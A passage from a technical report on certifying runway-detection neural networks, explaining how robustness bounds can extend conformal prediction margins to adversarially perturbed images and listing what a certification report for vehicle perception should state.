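For a single runway, a robustness proof could extend a conformal margin's guarantee to attacked images. Suppose bound propagation shows that no permitted perturbation of the received image moves any edge of the predicted box by more than 5 pixels. If an attacker altered the image within an l2 or l-infinity limit, the original lies within the same limit of the received image, so each edge of the box predicted on the original is at most 5 pixels away. Adding 5 pixels to each conformal margin then preserves the 70% guarantee under attack. Zouzou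 and colleagues mention related robust variants of conformal prediction, including one based on Lipschitz networks, but did not test their runway detectors under attack.

### What a report should state

Before a certificate can support a safety argument for a vehicle's perception, the accompanying report should state:

- the exact detector, including its weights, input size, thresholds and any smoothing, and whether the vehicle runs the same one;
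- the error that the certificate excludes, the required IoU, and whether the reference is a ground-truth box or the detector's own prediction;
- the perturbation set, with its norm, pixel scale and image size, and the real hazard it represents;
- whether the guarantee covers every perturbation or a share of random ones, with the sampling distribution, and whether its confidence applies to one bound, one object or the whole test;
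- how the testers chose the images, how many the detector got wrong before any perturbation, and how many cases the method proved, disproved or left undecided;
- the errors and hazards that the certificate does not cover, and the other evidence that addresses them.
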